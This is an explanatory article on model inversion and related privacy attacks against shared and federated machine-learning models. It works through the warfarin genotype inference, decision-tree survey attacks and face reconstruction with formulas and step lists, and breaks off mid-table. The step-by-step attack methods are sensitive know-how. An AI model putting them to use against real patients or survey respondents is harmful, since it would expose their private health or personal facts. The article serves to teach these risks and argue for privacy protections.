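# Model inversion attacks on shared machine-learning models, and the case for privacy guarantees in collaborative training

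## What do institutions share when they train a model together, and who could misuse it?

A model inversion attack uses access to a machine-learning model, or to the messages that institutions exchange while training one, to infer private facts about the people behind the data, such as a patient's genetic variant or the face that goes with a name. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the attack in papers published in 2014 and 2015. In collaborative training, several institutions train one model while each keeps its own data. Hospitals and banks use this arrangement to avoid moving their records. But they still share the model and the messages exchanged during training, and an attacker can study both.

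In the Cancer AI Alliance, four American cancer centers (Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore) want models that learn from the patients of all four, but none will send its records out. Before the alliance, a researcher studying another center's patients had to negotiate a data-sharing protocol and a transfer agreement for each study, according to Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025). For rare cancers, a single center may see too few patients to learn much from. By March 2026 the alliance had eight pilot projects under way (Fred Hutch, 2026). One concerns cancer that has spread to the bones, which happens to as many as half of all patients with metastatic disease. Early radiation can prevent fractures, but clinicians cannot irradiate everyone, so they want a model that identifies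 the patients at highest risk.

### What a model learns

A version of the bone model that is far too simple to be useful can illustrate the basic terms. A feature is a piece of information about a patient that the model uses. Here the only feature is a blood marker, and one patient's marker reads 2. A label is the correct answer attached to a training record, which is 1 if the patient later broke a bone and 0 if not. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn features into a prediction. This model has one parameter, currently 0.25, and multiplies it by the marker to get a fracture risk of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A real model has millions of parameters. The confidence score is the probability the model outputs for each possible answer, in this case 50% for a fracture and 50% for none.

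Suppose this patient did break a bone, so the label is 1. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and a common choice is the squared error, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. For the toy model it equals 2 × (prediction − label) × feature, or 2 × (−0.5) × 2 = −2. The gradient is negative, so a larger parameter would lower the loss. Training takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, the parameter rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the predicted risk rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the loss falls to 0.09.

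The patient's marker is one of the factors in that gradient, so a fracture patient with a marker of 1 would have produced −1.5 instead of −2. Because a gradient is calculated from a patient's record, it can carry information about that record out of the hospital.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning is a form of collaborative training in which participants send model updates, not data, to be averaged. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, calls that setting "cross-device" and contrasts it with "cross-silo" networks, in which a few organizations, such as banks or hospitals, take part and each has a great deal of data.

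A round begins when a central server sends the current model to every participant. Let hospitals A, B and C receive the toy model with its parameter at 0.25. Each trains it on its own patients and arrives at a different value, because its patients differ. Each then returns its result to the server along with the number of patients behind it:

| Hospital | Patients | Parameter after local training | Change |
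|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| C | 100 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The server weights each hospital by its share of the 1,000 patients: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.32. A plain average of the three values would be about 0.22, and would count C's 100 patients as much as A's 600. Averaging the changes with the same weights gives +0.07, which also brings the parameter to 0.32. The server sends the updated model back, and the next round starts. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the model performs well enough. In the bone project, each center trains on roughly 70% of its patients and holds out the other 30% to test the model.

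Each participant sends an update to the shared model. A hospital can send a gradient after every training step, or train for a while and send the changed parameters. McMahan and colleagues preferred averaging whole models because it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. An update can also cover only part of the model. The National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* page describes a project at four American centers to adapt MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, for matching patients to clinical trials. The centers exchange only small sets of add-on parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

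Clemens Grassberger, who is building the bone model, told Fred Hutch that the idea is "what we've always done in medicine," where doctors publish what they learned from their patients and leave out the details that would identify them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a journal article reports a few dozen averages that a person has read and thought about, while a model update can contain millions of numbers that nobody has read, and the hospital sends a new set every round.

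### Who sees what

Four kinds of thing leave a hospital that takes part, and they reach different people.

| What leaves | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The update of each round, with the patient count | The server, or the other participants if the network has no server |
| The merged model of each round | The server and every participant |
| The finished model | The participants, and anyone to whom they give or sell it |
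| Answers to queries about new patients | Anyone with an account, including a paying customer |

The server sees the most. In a post on protecting updates, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that under plain federated averaging the server receives each participant's update separately and could attack it. In the table of three hospitals, the server sees A's 0.45, B's 0.15 and C's 0.05, while everybody else sees 0.32. According to the European Union briefing, a model just trained on one hospital's data is also more likely than the merged model to reveal that data.

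How much damage a server can do depends on whether it follows the protocol. Security researchers call a server "honest but curious" if it carries out every step correctly but studies the information it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for instance by sending one hospital an altered model designed to make the hospital's update expose more than it otherwise would. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), written for British organizations, lists risks of both kinds. An attacker may observe gradients, watch the model change over time or pick out a single participant's update, and may also manipulate the model. A hospital may notice that an altered model is odd, but a server that only studies what it receives leaves no evidence.

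Fellow participants see less than the server, but they can sometimes work out one another's parameters from the merged model. Hospital B knows the merged value, 0.32, and its own contribution. If it also knows the patient counts, it can subtract its contribution and find that A and C together averaged about 0.39. With only two hospitals in the network, the subtraction would reveal the other's parameters exactly. Small networks are common enough for this to be a real concern. In the brain-imaging network that *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes, the server picked two of three sites in each round and averaged their models by sample size. A site in the round that knew the sample sizes and which other site was taking part could have worked out that site's model. Wilson's thesis, *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, finds that a curious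 participant can recover other participants' records while following the protocol throughout.

Official bodies disagree about how often gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training records from an update, would succeed. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from a UK government unit in a series with NIST, uses the example of a consortium of banks training a fraud detector and warns that attackers can "often" extract raw data from updates. The European Union briefing expects reconstruction to work for only a fraction of the training data, and in most cases perhaps not at all. The specialist literature can also be inconsistent. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists gradient leakage among the threats, but its background section describes updates as not reflecting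 private information about users.

Once training ends, the finished model may be attacked by someone who had no part in making it. Hiding the updates does not prevent these attacks. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a model may leak information about its training data even if cryptography kept that data confidential throughout training.

### White-box and black-box access

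A partner hospital that downloads the finished model has white-box access because it holds the parameters and can compute anything from them, including gradients. A customer who pays to send in patient records and read the model's answers has black-box access. NIST uses "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and calls intermediate cases "gray-box". NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

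The term "black-box" covers a wide range of services. One may return only a label ("high risk"), another a confidence score, and a third an explanation of how much each feature pushed the prediction up or down. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit such explanations, object to grouping these services together. Their clearest example is a service that hides its parameters but reports, with each prediction, how strongly the output responds to each feature. If the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results, those responses are the parameters, so one query reveals all of them. The review also cites an experiment on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, in which 10 queries of this kind produced a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when the service returned only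 labels.

Limiting outsiders to querying a hosted model gives less protection against white-box attacks than it seems to. An attacker who can build a good copy of the model can run those attacks on the copy, and NIST observes that copying a model is often a step toward another attack.

### What an attacker can learn

Attribute inference means inferring an unknown feature of a person when some of their other features are known. For example, an insurer might know an applicant's age, diagnosis, scan results and the risk score that the hospital's model gave her, but not whether she smokes. It could run the model twice, once with "smoker" filled in and once with "non-smoker", and check which version reproduces the score. Someone without the model could still guess from general smoking statistics, which is called imputation, so the harm done by the model is how much it improves on that guess.

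Class reconstruction produces an input typical of one of the model's output classes. For example, a hospital might unlock its drug cabinets with a model that recognizes staff faces, with one class per employee. An attacker can start from a blank image and keep adjusting it until the model is confident that it shows employee 17. The result may resemble employee 17, though NIST says that this kind of attack produces images similar to the training images, not the training images themselves. The same procedure run on a "fracture" class would produce a blend of many patients, and it is hard to say whose privacy that would violate.

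In record reconstruction, the attacker recovers a particular training example, exactly or nearly so. Of all these attacks, it is the most like an ordinary data breach. For example, the first model planned for the National Cancer Institute network will predict breast cancer risk from mammograms and genetic variants, and an attacker could use record reconstruction to try to recover one woman's mammogram from it.

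Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. A common version relies on training lowering the model's loss more on the training records than on other records. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record he already has and guesses "member" if it is lower than the average for training examples. If the model was trained only on people with a rare disease, confirming membership reveals that person's diagnosis. Fred Hutch expects pooled training to be especially useful for rare cancers, so the patients who stand to benefit are also exposed to this risk.

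Attacks on a shared model can also expose confidential information about an institution. Property inference, another attack in the NIST taxonomy, estimates facts about a whole training set, such as the share of patients with some sensitive trait. A hospital may not want a competitor to know this even if no patient can be identified.

Sources define "model inversion" differently. NIST applies the term to class reconstruction and lists attribute inference as a separate attack. Oksuz and colleagues count attribute inference as partial inversion, which fits the broad sense of using a model to infer all or part of the inputs behind it. Membership inference recovers no input, so *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists it alongside inversion in a family of attacks that use a model to learn about its data.

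### Whose record is at risk

Oksuz and colleagues point out that inversion can expose a record someone has just submitted for a prediction, as well as the data used to train the model. In one attack they review, the attacker sends his own records to a prediction service and collects the explanation returned with each one. From these pairs, he learns to reconstruct a record from its explanation. He then obtains another customer's explanation report and infers her features from it.

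Such a case involves three people: the physician who sent the query, the patient it describes, and the thief who has the report. Many descriptions of black-box attacks do not distinguish between them, which makes it harder to see whom each protection covers. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output, usually covers the people in the training set. If the hospital applied it only during training, it would not protect this patient, because her record was not in that set.

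## How can a drug-dosing formula reveal a patient's genes?

Model inversion takes its name from an attack that infers a person's details from a model's output, as when an insurer works out from a risk score whether an applicant smokes. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) applied the attack to a formula that calculates a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from their genes, age, weight and other details. An attacker who already knows the dose can work backward to the genes.

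### Why warfarin needs a formula

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes in people who have atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or have had a heart valve replaced. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. One patient may need ten times as much as another. Complications from wrong doses are among the most common reasons for emergency room visits, according to *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019).

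Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose, measure how long the patient's blood takes to clot, and adjust the dose. This can take many clinic visits over weeks or months. The dose that keeps clotting time in the target range is the patient's stable dose, and the attacker will use it.

Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference in the warfarin dose patients need. Each shares its name with the enzyme it encodes. *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guidelines for Pharmacogenetics-guided Warfarin dosing* (Johnson, Caudle and colleagues, 2016) explains that warfarin works by blocking the VKORC1 enzyme, which recycles vitamin K for clotting, while the CYP2C9 enzyme breaks the drug down. Everyone carries two copies of each gene. VKORC1 has a common variant, G, and a less common one, A, so a patient's genotype is G/G, A/G or A/A. CYP2C9 has three main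 variants, numbered 1, 2 and 3, which make six possible pairs. People with variant 2 or 3 break warfarin down more slowly, so they need less of it.

VKORC1 has a large effect on the warfarin dose a patient needs. In *Effect of VKORC1 haplotypes on transcriptional regulation and warfarin dose*, patients with two low-dose versions of the gene needed an average of 2.7 mg a day, patients with one needed 4.9 mg, and patients with none needed 6.2 mg.

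### The consortium's formula

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected data on warfarin patients from 21 sites in nine countries, hoping to predict the right dose from the start. In *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), the consortium fitted two formulas, one with genetic data and one without, to 4,043 patients and tested both on another 1,009. Among patients who needed 21 mg a week or less, the genetic formula came within 20% of the right dose for 49.4%, and the formula without genes for 33.3%. Among those who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8% and 7.2%. A fixed dose of 35 mg a week was not within 20% of the right dose for anyone in either group, according to the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009).

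Eric Lantz worked on both the consortium's formula and the attack on it. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records* (2016), he recalls that a more complicated model was slightly more accurate than linear regression, with an average error of 8.2 mg a week against 8.3. The consortium published the linear regression because doctors were familiar with it and might have distrusted a "black box".

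The formula starts at 5.6044. It subtracts 0.2614 for each decade of age and adds 0.0087 for each centimeter of height and 0.0128 for each kilogram of weight. It subtracts 0.8677 for the A/G genotype of VKORC1 or 1.6974 for A/A, and between 0.5211 and 2.3312 for any CYP2C9 pair other than 1/1. It also has smaller terms for race and larger ones for certain drugs that interact with warfarin. The square of the total is the weekly dose in milligrams.

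Take a white patient of 60 who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg, takes none of the interacting drugs and has the 1/1 type of CYP2C9. The formula gives:

| VKORC1 genotype | Total | Weekly dose (total squared) |
|---|---|---|
| G/G | 6.54 | 43 mg |
| A/G | 5.67 | 32 mg |
| A/A | 4.84 | 23 mg |

A doctor uses this table to go from a patient's genotype to a dose. Someone who knows that the patient settled on 24 mg a week can use it in reverse to guess that the genotype is A/A.

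Working backward from the dose to the genes is less reliable than it looks. The formula's predictions miss the true dose by 8.5 mg a week on average, so a patient on 24 mg could well be A/G. Different combinations of genes can also give almost the same predicted dose. If the same patient had G/G and the 1/3 type of CYP2C9, the formula would predict 31 mg, close to its prediction for A/G with 1/1. The attacker therefore needs a way to weigh the possibilities.

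### What the attacker knows

The consortium's data are public, with names removed. Fredrikson and colleagues used them as a stand-in for the many similar datasets that medical researchers keep private while publishing formulas derived from them. They excluded patients with a missing genotype, leaving 2,644 for training and 853 for validation, and trained their own linear model on the training set.

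The attacker has black-box access to the model and knows the patient's stable dose. He also knows how common each value of each feature is among the patients, such as the share with each genotype, and how large the model's errors tend to be. Researchers often publish both kinds of statistic with a model.

The study also gave the attacker some background on the patient, in two versions. In one, he knows only age, race, height and weight. In the other, he knows everything in the record except the genotypes, including medical history and other drugs. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classes the attack as attribute inference. Later work of this kind typically assumes that the attacker knows every feature but one, so the version with only demographics is an unusually hard test.

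### Trying every possible patient

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker lists every complete patient record that agrees with what he knows. If only the VKORC1 genotype is missing, there are three such records, one for each genotype.
2. He runs each record through the model and notes the predicted dose.
3. He gives each record a weight, which is larger if the predicted dose is close to the patient's true dose and if the record's feature values are common.
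4. He adds up the weights of all the records that share a genotype, and guesses the genotype with the largest total.

For a genotype v, the total is

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × pₙ(xₙ)

where the sum runs over every candidate record x that has genotype v. Here y is the patient's true dose and f(x) is the dose that the model predicts for the candidate. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x). For linear regression, Fredrikson and colleagues take it from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on the prediction. The remaining terms are the shares of patients who have each of the candidate's feature values. Features that the attacker already knows have the same value in every candidate, so their shares do not affect the choice.

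The score comes from the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The attacker wants the probability of genotype v given the background he knows and the dose, which equals

Pr(v, background, dose) / Pr

The bottom of this fraction is the same for every genotype, so the attacker can ignore it when comparing them. The top is the total probability of all complete records that have genotype v and match everything else he knows. To calculate it, he would need to know how common each combination of features is, such as being 60 years old, diabetic and A/A, but he knows only how common each feature is separately.

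Fredrikson and colleagues fill this gap with the principle of maximum entropy. The attacker assumes a population that matches the known shares but has no further pattern. The features are then independent, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate shares. If 30% of patients have the A/A genotype and 20% have diabetes, the attacker assumes that 6% have both.

On that assumption the guess is optimal, meaning no other method working from the same information would be wrong less often on average. The claim is limited because real features are related, as race and VKORC1 are. When the consortium added genes to its formula, the term for Black patients changed from raising the dose to lowering it, and the race terms could have been dropped with little effect on the error. Lantz infers that race had been acting as an imperfect substitute for VKORC1. He concedes that the features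 are not independent but argues that an attacker who has only the separate shares cannot do better. A real attacker, however, could look up how common each genotype is among people of the patient's race and start from better odds.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient can have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a gene variant that affects her dose of a drug. The attacker knows everything else about her, including her true dose of 20 mg. The model's errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mg.

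| Copies | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 20 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 35 mg | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 27 mg | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 19 mg | 0.980 | 0.196 | 0.56 |

The fit is the height of the bell curve relative to its peak. For one copy, the prediction is 7 mg too high, so the fit is exp(−7² / (2 × 5²)) = 0.375. Dividing each number in the fifth column by the column's total, 0.351, gives the probabilities. The attacker guesses two copies. Without the model, he would have had to guess zero or one, each with a 40% chance of being right, and two copies would have seemed least likely.

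The more common number of copies can be the better guess even when it fits the dose less well. If the patient's dose were 22 mg, it would still be closer to the 19 mg predicted for two copies than to the 27 mg predicted for one. But one copy is twice as common, so the attacker would guess one copy, which would have a probability of 0.57.

A less accurate model would reveal less about a patient's genes, but it would also be less useful to a doctor. If the standard deviation were 10 mg instead of 5, the probability that a patient taking 20 mg has two copies would be only 0.31. The attacker would then switch to guessing one copy, which would be wrong if she had two.

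Step 4 matters once a second feature is unknown. Suppose the attacker does not know whether the patient takes amiodarone, a heart drug that reduces the amount of warfarin people need. Say 10% of patients take it and it lowers the predicted dose by 6 mg. There are now six candidate records, two for each number of copies. The one-copy patient on amiodarone has a predicted dose of 21 mg, which fits very well, but the record's weight is small because few patients take the drug. Adding the two weights for each number of copies gives 0.03 for zero copies, 0.47 for one and 0.50 for two. The attacker still guesses two copies, but one copy is now almost as likely.

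### How well the guesses did

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right for only 36% of patients, because the three genotypes are almost equally common (36%, 34% and 30% in the slides that Fredrikson and colleagues presented). With the model and the patient's dose, they guessed correctly for up to 58%. Lantz's thesis reports 57.7% when the attacker also knew the patient's full background and 53.2% when the attacker also knew only demographics. Lantz did not weight the genotypes by their shares, but this matters little when the shares are so similar. Most of the attacker's gain came from the dose and a few facts that a neighbor might know, and the patient's medical history added less than five points.

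To see how much better the attack could have done, Fredrikson and colleagues trained a standard statistical model directly on the patient data to predict genotypes. This model was about five points more accurate than the attack. But the attack had a slightly better AUC, which measures how well a method tells the genotypes apart regardless of how common each one is (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So an attacker with the dosing formula could predict genotypes about as well as someone who trained a model on the patient records.

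Lantz also simulated an attacker who had the consortium's data with the names removed and looked for rows that matched what he knew about a patient. For people in the dataset, this attacker found the right genotype at least 97% of the time, even when he knew only their demographics and dose. Publishing the formula instead of the data removed most of that risk.

At 58% accuracy, the attacker is still wrong about more than four patients in ten. But that figure is an average, and the risk varies between patients. In the invented example, the attacker is unsure whether a patient on 20 mg has one copy or two, but can be 99% sure that a patient on 45 mg has none. Patients with unusual doses are likely to be the most exposed. The 36% baseline is also debatable. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) rejects it as too weak, because the attack did almost as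 well on patients whose data had not been used in training.

### Why the second gene resisted

The attack on CYP2C9 did no better than always guessing the most common type, 1/1, which is right for about 75% of patients. The purpose-built model did not beat that baseline either, so the attack was not the cause of the failure. Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that linear models predict this gene poorly. A later study of defenses, *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), used the same data but left out CYP2C9 because of its low correlation with dose and demographics.

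CYP2C9's slow variants strongly affect the dose for people who carry them, but few people do, so the gene explains less of the variation in dose between patients than VKORC1 does. In *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008), each copy of variant 3 lowered the dose by 33% and each copy of variant 2 by 19%, while each copy of the VKORC1 variant lowered it by 28%. VKORC1 accounts for about 27% of the variation, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. Estimates for CYP2C9 among Europeans range from 6% to 19%, and *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* attributes the lower figures in most other groups mainly to the slow variants being rarer there.

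The attacker needs much stronger evidence to guess a rare genotype than a common one. Suppose that 75% of patients have the 1/1 type and 7.5% have 1/3. The attacker will guess 1/3 only if the patient's dose fits that type at least ten times as well as it fits 1/1. For the 60-year-old patient with G/G, the formula predicts 43 mg with 1/1 and 31 mg with 1/3. If the patient takes exactly 31 mg, the dose fits 1/3 only about 1.8 times as well, because the formula's average error is 8.5 mg and a 12 mg gap is not unusual. The dose would have to be as low as 14 mg for the attacker to guess 1/3. The VKORC1 types are nearly equally common, so even a small difference in fit can change the attacker's guess.

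Lantz also tried the attack without the shares. Accuracy on CYP2C9 fell to 51.7% with the full background and 40.9% with demographics alone, far below the roughly 75% achieved by always guessing 1/1. But the AUC was 0.71 and 0.67, so this version was better at picking out people with the rarer types. When Lantz put the shares back, accuracy returned to about the baseline and the AUC dropped to 0.54. Always guessing 1/1 reveals nothing about any individual patient. The less accurate version is more useful to an attacker who wants to find carriers of a rare variant and does not mind false alarms, so the attack's failure on CYP2C9 is less complete than one would conclude from the 75% figure alone.

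### What the attack requires

The attacker must know the patient's stable dose to compare it with the formula's predictions. Without it, the attacker can only guess from how common each genotype is in the population. A warfarin dose is not public, but it is much easier to find out than a genotype, since a pharmacist, an insurer or a relative who sees the pill bottle may know it.

The model must also carry enough information about the unknown feature. Fredrikson and colleagues describe a model that only checks whether its single input is above or below a cutoff. Its output rules out some values, but if the input has very many possible values, the attacker's chance of guessing the right one stays close to zero.

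This formula posed little practical danger. Clinics were not using such models when the study appeared, and co-author Thomas Ristenpart told the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery that "the public doesn't need to worry" (*Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*). Johnson and colleagues expected doctors to rely less on warfarin as they adopted newer blood thinners, which these two genes are not known to affect. Fredrikson was concerned about medical models more broadly, and asked whether someone could use one to find out that a patient smokes, or has diabetes or cancer. The attack algorithm is not specific to genes, so in principle it works for any feature that influences a model's output.

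The feature must have few possible values, however, because the attacker tries them all. VKORC1 has three genotypes and CYP2C9 has six. Each additional unknown feature multiplies the number of records to test, and ten unknown features with eight values each would make more than a billion. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest testing a random sample when there are too many records, and Lantz sorted numerical features such as weight into a few ranges. These shortcuts help when a medical record has a few gaps, but not when the attacker wants to reconstruct a photograph of a face, because thousands of pixels are unknown and there are too many possible faces to run the model on each one.

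## How can a confidence score reveal a survey answer or a face?

Each picture in the AT&T face database, a collection for testing face recognition, measures 92 by 112 pixels and so has 10,304 unknown features. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible pictures would have more than 3,000 digits, so an attacker cannot try them all the way he does with genotypes.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, got around this limit by using the confidence scores that many models report with their answers. They also returned to features with few possible values, such as a yes-or-no survey answer, where trying every value is easy but the 2014 method turned out to guess badly.

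### What the counts in a decision tree give away

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record. Each path through the tests ends in a prediction, the most common label among the training examples that followed that path. BigML, a company that hosts models, let users publish trees for black-box or white-box access. Customers who downloaded a white-box tree also got the number of training examples on each path, from which they could calculate the confidence of each prediction.

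Suppose someone surveys 100 people, 20 of whom admit to cheating on a partner, and uses the answers to train a decision tree that predicts how people like their steak. These numbers are invented.

| Path | Prediction | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | Well done | 80 |
| Smokes, has cheated | Rare | 18 |
| Smokes, has not cheated | Well done | 2 |

The attacker knows that one respondent smokes and likes her steak rare, and wants to know whether she has cheated. With black-box access, he uses the 2014 method and tries both answers. The tree predicts rare if he fills in "has cheated" and well done if he fills in "has not cheated". Unlike a dose, which can be off by a little or a lot, a steak prediction is either right or wrong, so he replaces the bell curve with a table of how often the tree makes each mistake. Suppose the tree predicts rare for 70% of the people who like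 rare steak and well done for the other 30%, and 20% of respondents said they had cheated. He multiplies the rate for each prediction by the share of people who gave the matching answer about cheating. This gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for cheating and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against, so he guesses that she has not cheated. For a non-smoker, the tree makes the same prediction either way, so only the shares count and he always guesses "no".

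With white-box access he can see that 18 of the 20 smokers were cheaters. Fredrikson and colleagues turn this into a score for each possible answer v:

score(v) = Pr(v) × A(v) / B(v)

Pr(v) is the share of all respondents who gave answer v. A(v) is the share of training examples on the paths open to someone with answer v and the target's known answers. B(v) is the share on all the paths open to anyone with answer v. The fraction A(v)/B(v) therefore estimates how many of the people with answer v would end up where the target did. (The printed formula sums over the same paths above and below the line, so the two sums would cancel. The upper sum has to cover only the paths that fit the known answers, as it does here.)

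For "has cheated", the score is 0.2 × 0.18 / (0.80 + 0.18) = 0.037. For "has not cheated", it is 0.8 × 0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02) = 0.020. Using this formula, which does not include her taste in steak, the attacker now guesses that she has cheated, with a probability of 65%.

The raw counts would have made him 90% sure. The formula makes him less sure because the path for non-smokers includes no question about cheating, so all 80 of them count toward B(v) for both answers. This makes the rarer answer look less likely than it is. An attacker who follows the formula will accuse few people, and mostly those for whom the counts are lopsided.

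### Two surveys

Fredrikson and colleagues tested both attacks on trees that BigML's users had published. The data behind the trees were public, so the researchers could check every guess. One tree was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight about how Americans like their steak, which also asked about infidelity. After removing people who had skipped a relevant question, they had 332 rows. The other tree used the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, to predict how happy people were in their marriages. That dataset had 16,127 usable rows, and the sensitive question was whether the person had watched an X-rated movie in the past year.

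The researchers measured precision, the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that were correct, and recall, the share of the true "yes" answers that the attacker found. For comparison, they trained a decision tree directly on the survey data to predict the sensitive answer.

| | Steak: precision | Steak: recall | Marriage: precision | Marriage: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |
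| Black-box attack | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Tree trained on the survey data | 100% | 98.6% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

In the steak survey, these percentages imply that about 57 people had admitted to cheating. The white-box attack identified 12 of them and no one else. The black-box attack also identified 12, but wrongly identified two other people as cheaters. In the marriage survey, about 3,000 people had watched such a movie. The white-box attack found about 20 of them. The black-box attack identified about 80 people and was wrong about roughly 50 of them.

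The average respondent with something to hide was therefore fairly safe, especially in the marriage survey, where the attack missed more than 99% of them. Even the tree trained on the survey data found only 2.3% of them, so the other answers held little information about the sensitive one. An attacker's "no" also meant almost nothing, because he says "no" about nearly everybody. But the attack fully revealed the sensitive answers of the twenty people he did name. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) evaluates attacks for this kind of attacker, who wants to identify some records with high confidence and does not need to be right about the rest.

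The perfect precision comes from small groups of twelve and twenty people, and another tree might well produce some false accusations. The attacker also knew nearly all of each person's other answers, and his precision was much worse for people whose answers had not been used to train the tree.

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, hides most of this. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, worked with the same marriage survey and point out that always guessing "no" is right for 80.2% of people while identifying nobody. The white-box attack of 2015 scored 80.3%. (The 2015 study gives 82.0% for always guessing "no", which cannot be right, because the white-box attack changed some of those guesses to "yes" and was correct each time.)

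Mehnaz and colleagues blame the low recall of the black-box attack on its use of the shares, which pull nearly every guess toward "no". Their own attacker ignores the shares and relies on the model doing better when it gets the true answer. He submits the record once with "yes" and once with "no":

- If the model's prediction is right for only one of them, he chooses that one.
- If it is right for both, he chooses the one with the higher confidence score.
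- If it is wrong for both, he chooses the one with the lower confidence score.

On a new tree trained on 15,235 people from the survey, the first rule applied to 2,387 of them and gave the true answer for 1,555, or 65%. Across all respondents, the attack had much higher recall than the 2015 black-box attack and somewhat better precision, but lower accuracy, so it also produced more false positives. Against a neural network trained on the same data, it did little better than random guessing.

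### From a name to a face

The face attack is a class reconstruction, in which the attacker has a name and wants a picture. Training holds the record fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the record:

1. The attacker defines a cost, which is one minus the model's confidence that the picture shows the target. He can add a term for anything else he knows about the picture, and leaves it at zero if he has only the name.
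2. He starts with a blank image, in which every pixel is 0.
3. He calculates the gradient of the cost for every pixel, multiplies it by 0.1 and moves each pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the cost.
4. He cleans up the result, for example by removing noise and sharpening edges. For two of the three models in the study, this step does nothing.
5. He repeats steps 3 and 4 up to 5,000 times. He stops early if the cost is no lower than the highest of the last 100 values, or if it passes a threshold.
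6. He keeps the picture with the lowest cost.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the model's confidence in the target is 1 / (1 + e^−(4a − 4b)), where a is the brightness of the left pixel and b that of the right. For an all-black image, the confidence is 0.5, and its gradient is +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. The attacker brightens the left pixel to 0.1 and leaves the right one black, since it cannot get any darker. The confidence rises to 0.60. After this one step, the attacker has learned that the target looks brighter on the left.

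The study gives conflicting rules for the 0.99 threshold in step 5. In the text, the search ends when the cost is at least 0.99, but in the printed algorithm it ends when the cost is at most 0.99. With 40 names to choose from, a blank image would have a cost of around 0.975, so the algorithm's rule would end the search after one step. The intended threshold was probably a confidence of 99%.

The extra term in step 1 is for a second attack, in which the attacker has a photograph with a blurred face. He starts from the blurred image and looks for a sharp face that the model recognizes. This can work only if the model was trained on images of the person in the photograph.

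Both the tree attack and the face attack are now standard testing tools. NIST's *Resources* page lists the versions in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks. According to the library's *Model Inversion* documentation, the face algorithm is suitable for any classifier that has continuous features and gives access to its gradients.

### The line-up

The AT&T database has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Fredrikson and colleagues used seven per person for training and three for testing, and attacked three kinds of neural network. Softmax regression, the simplest, connects the pixels directly to the names. A multilayer perceptron adds a hidden layer of 3,000 units between them. A stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers that learn to compress a picture and restore it.

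| Model | Recognition error | Average steps | Average time per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
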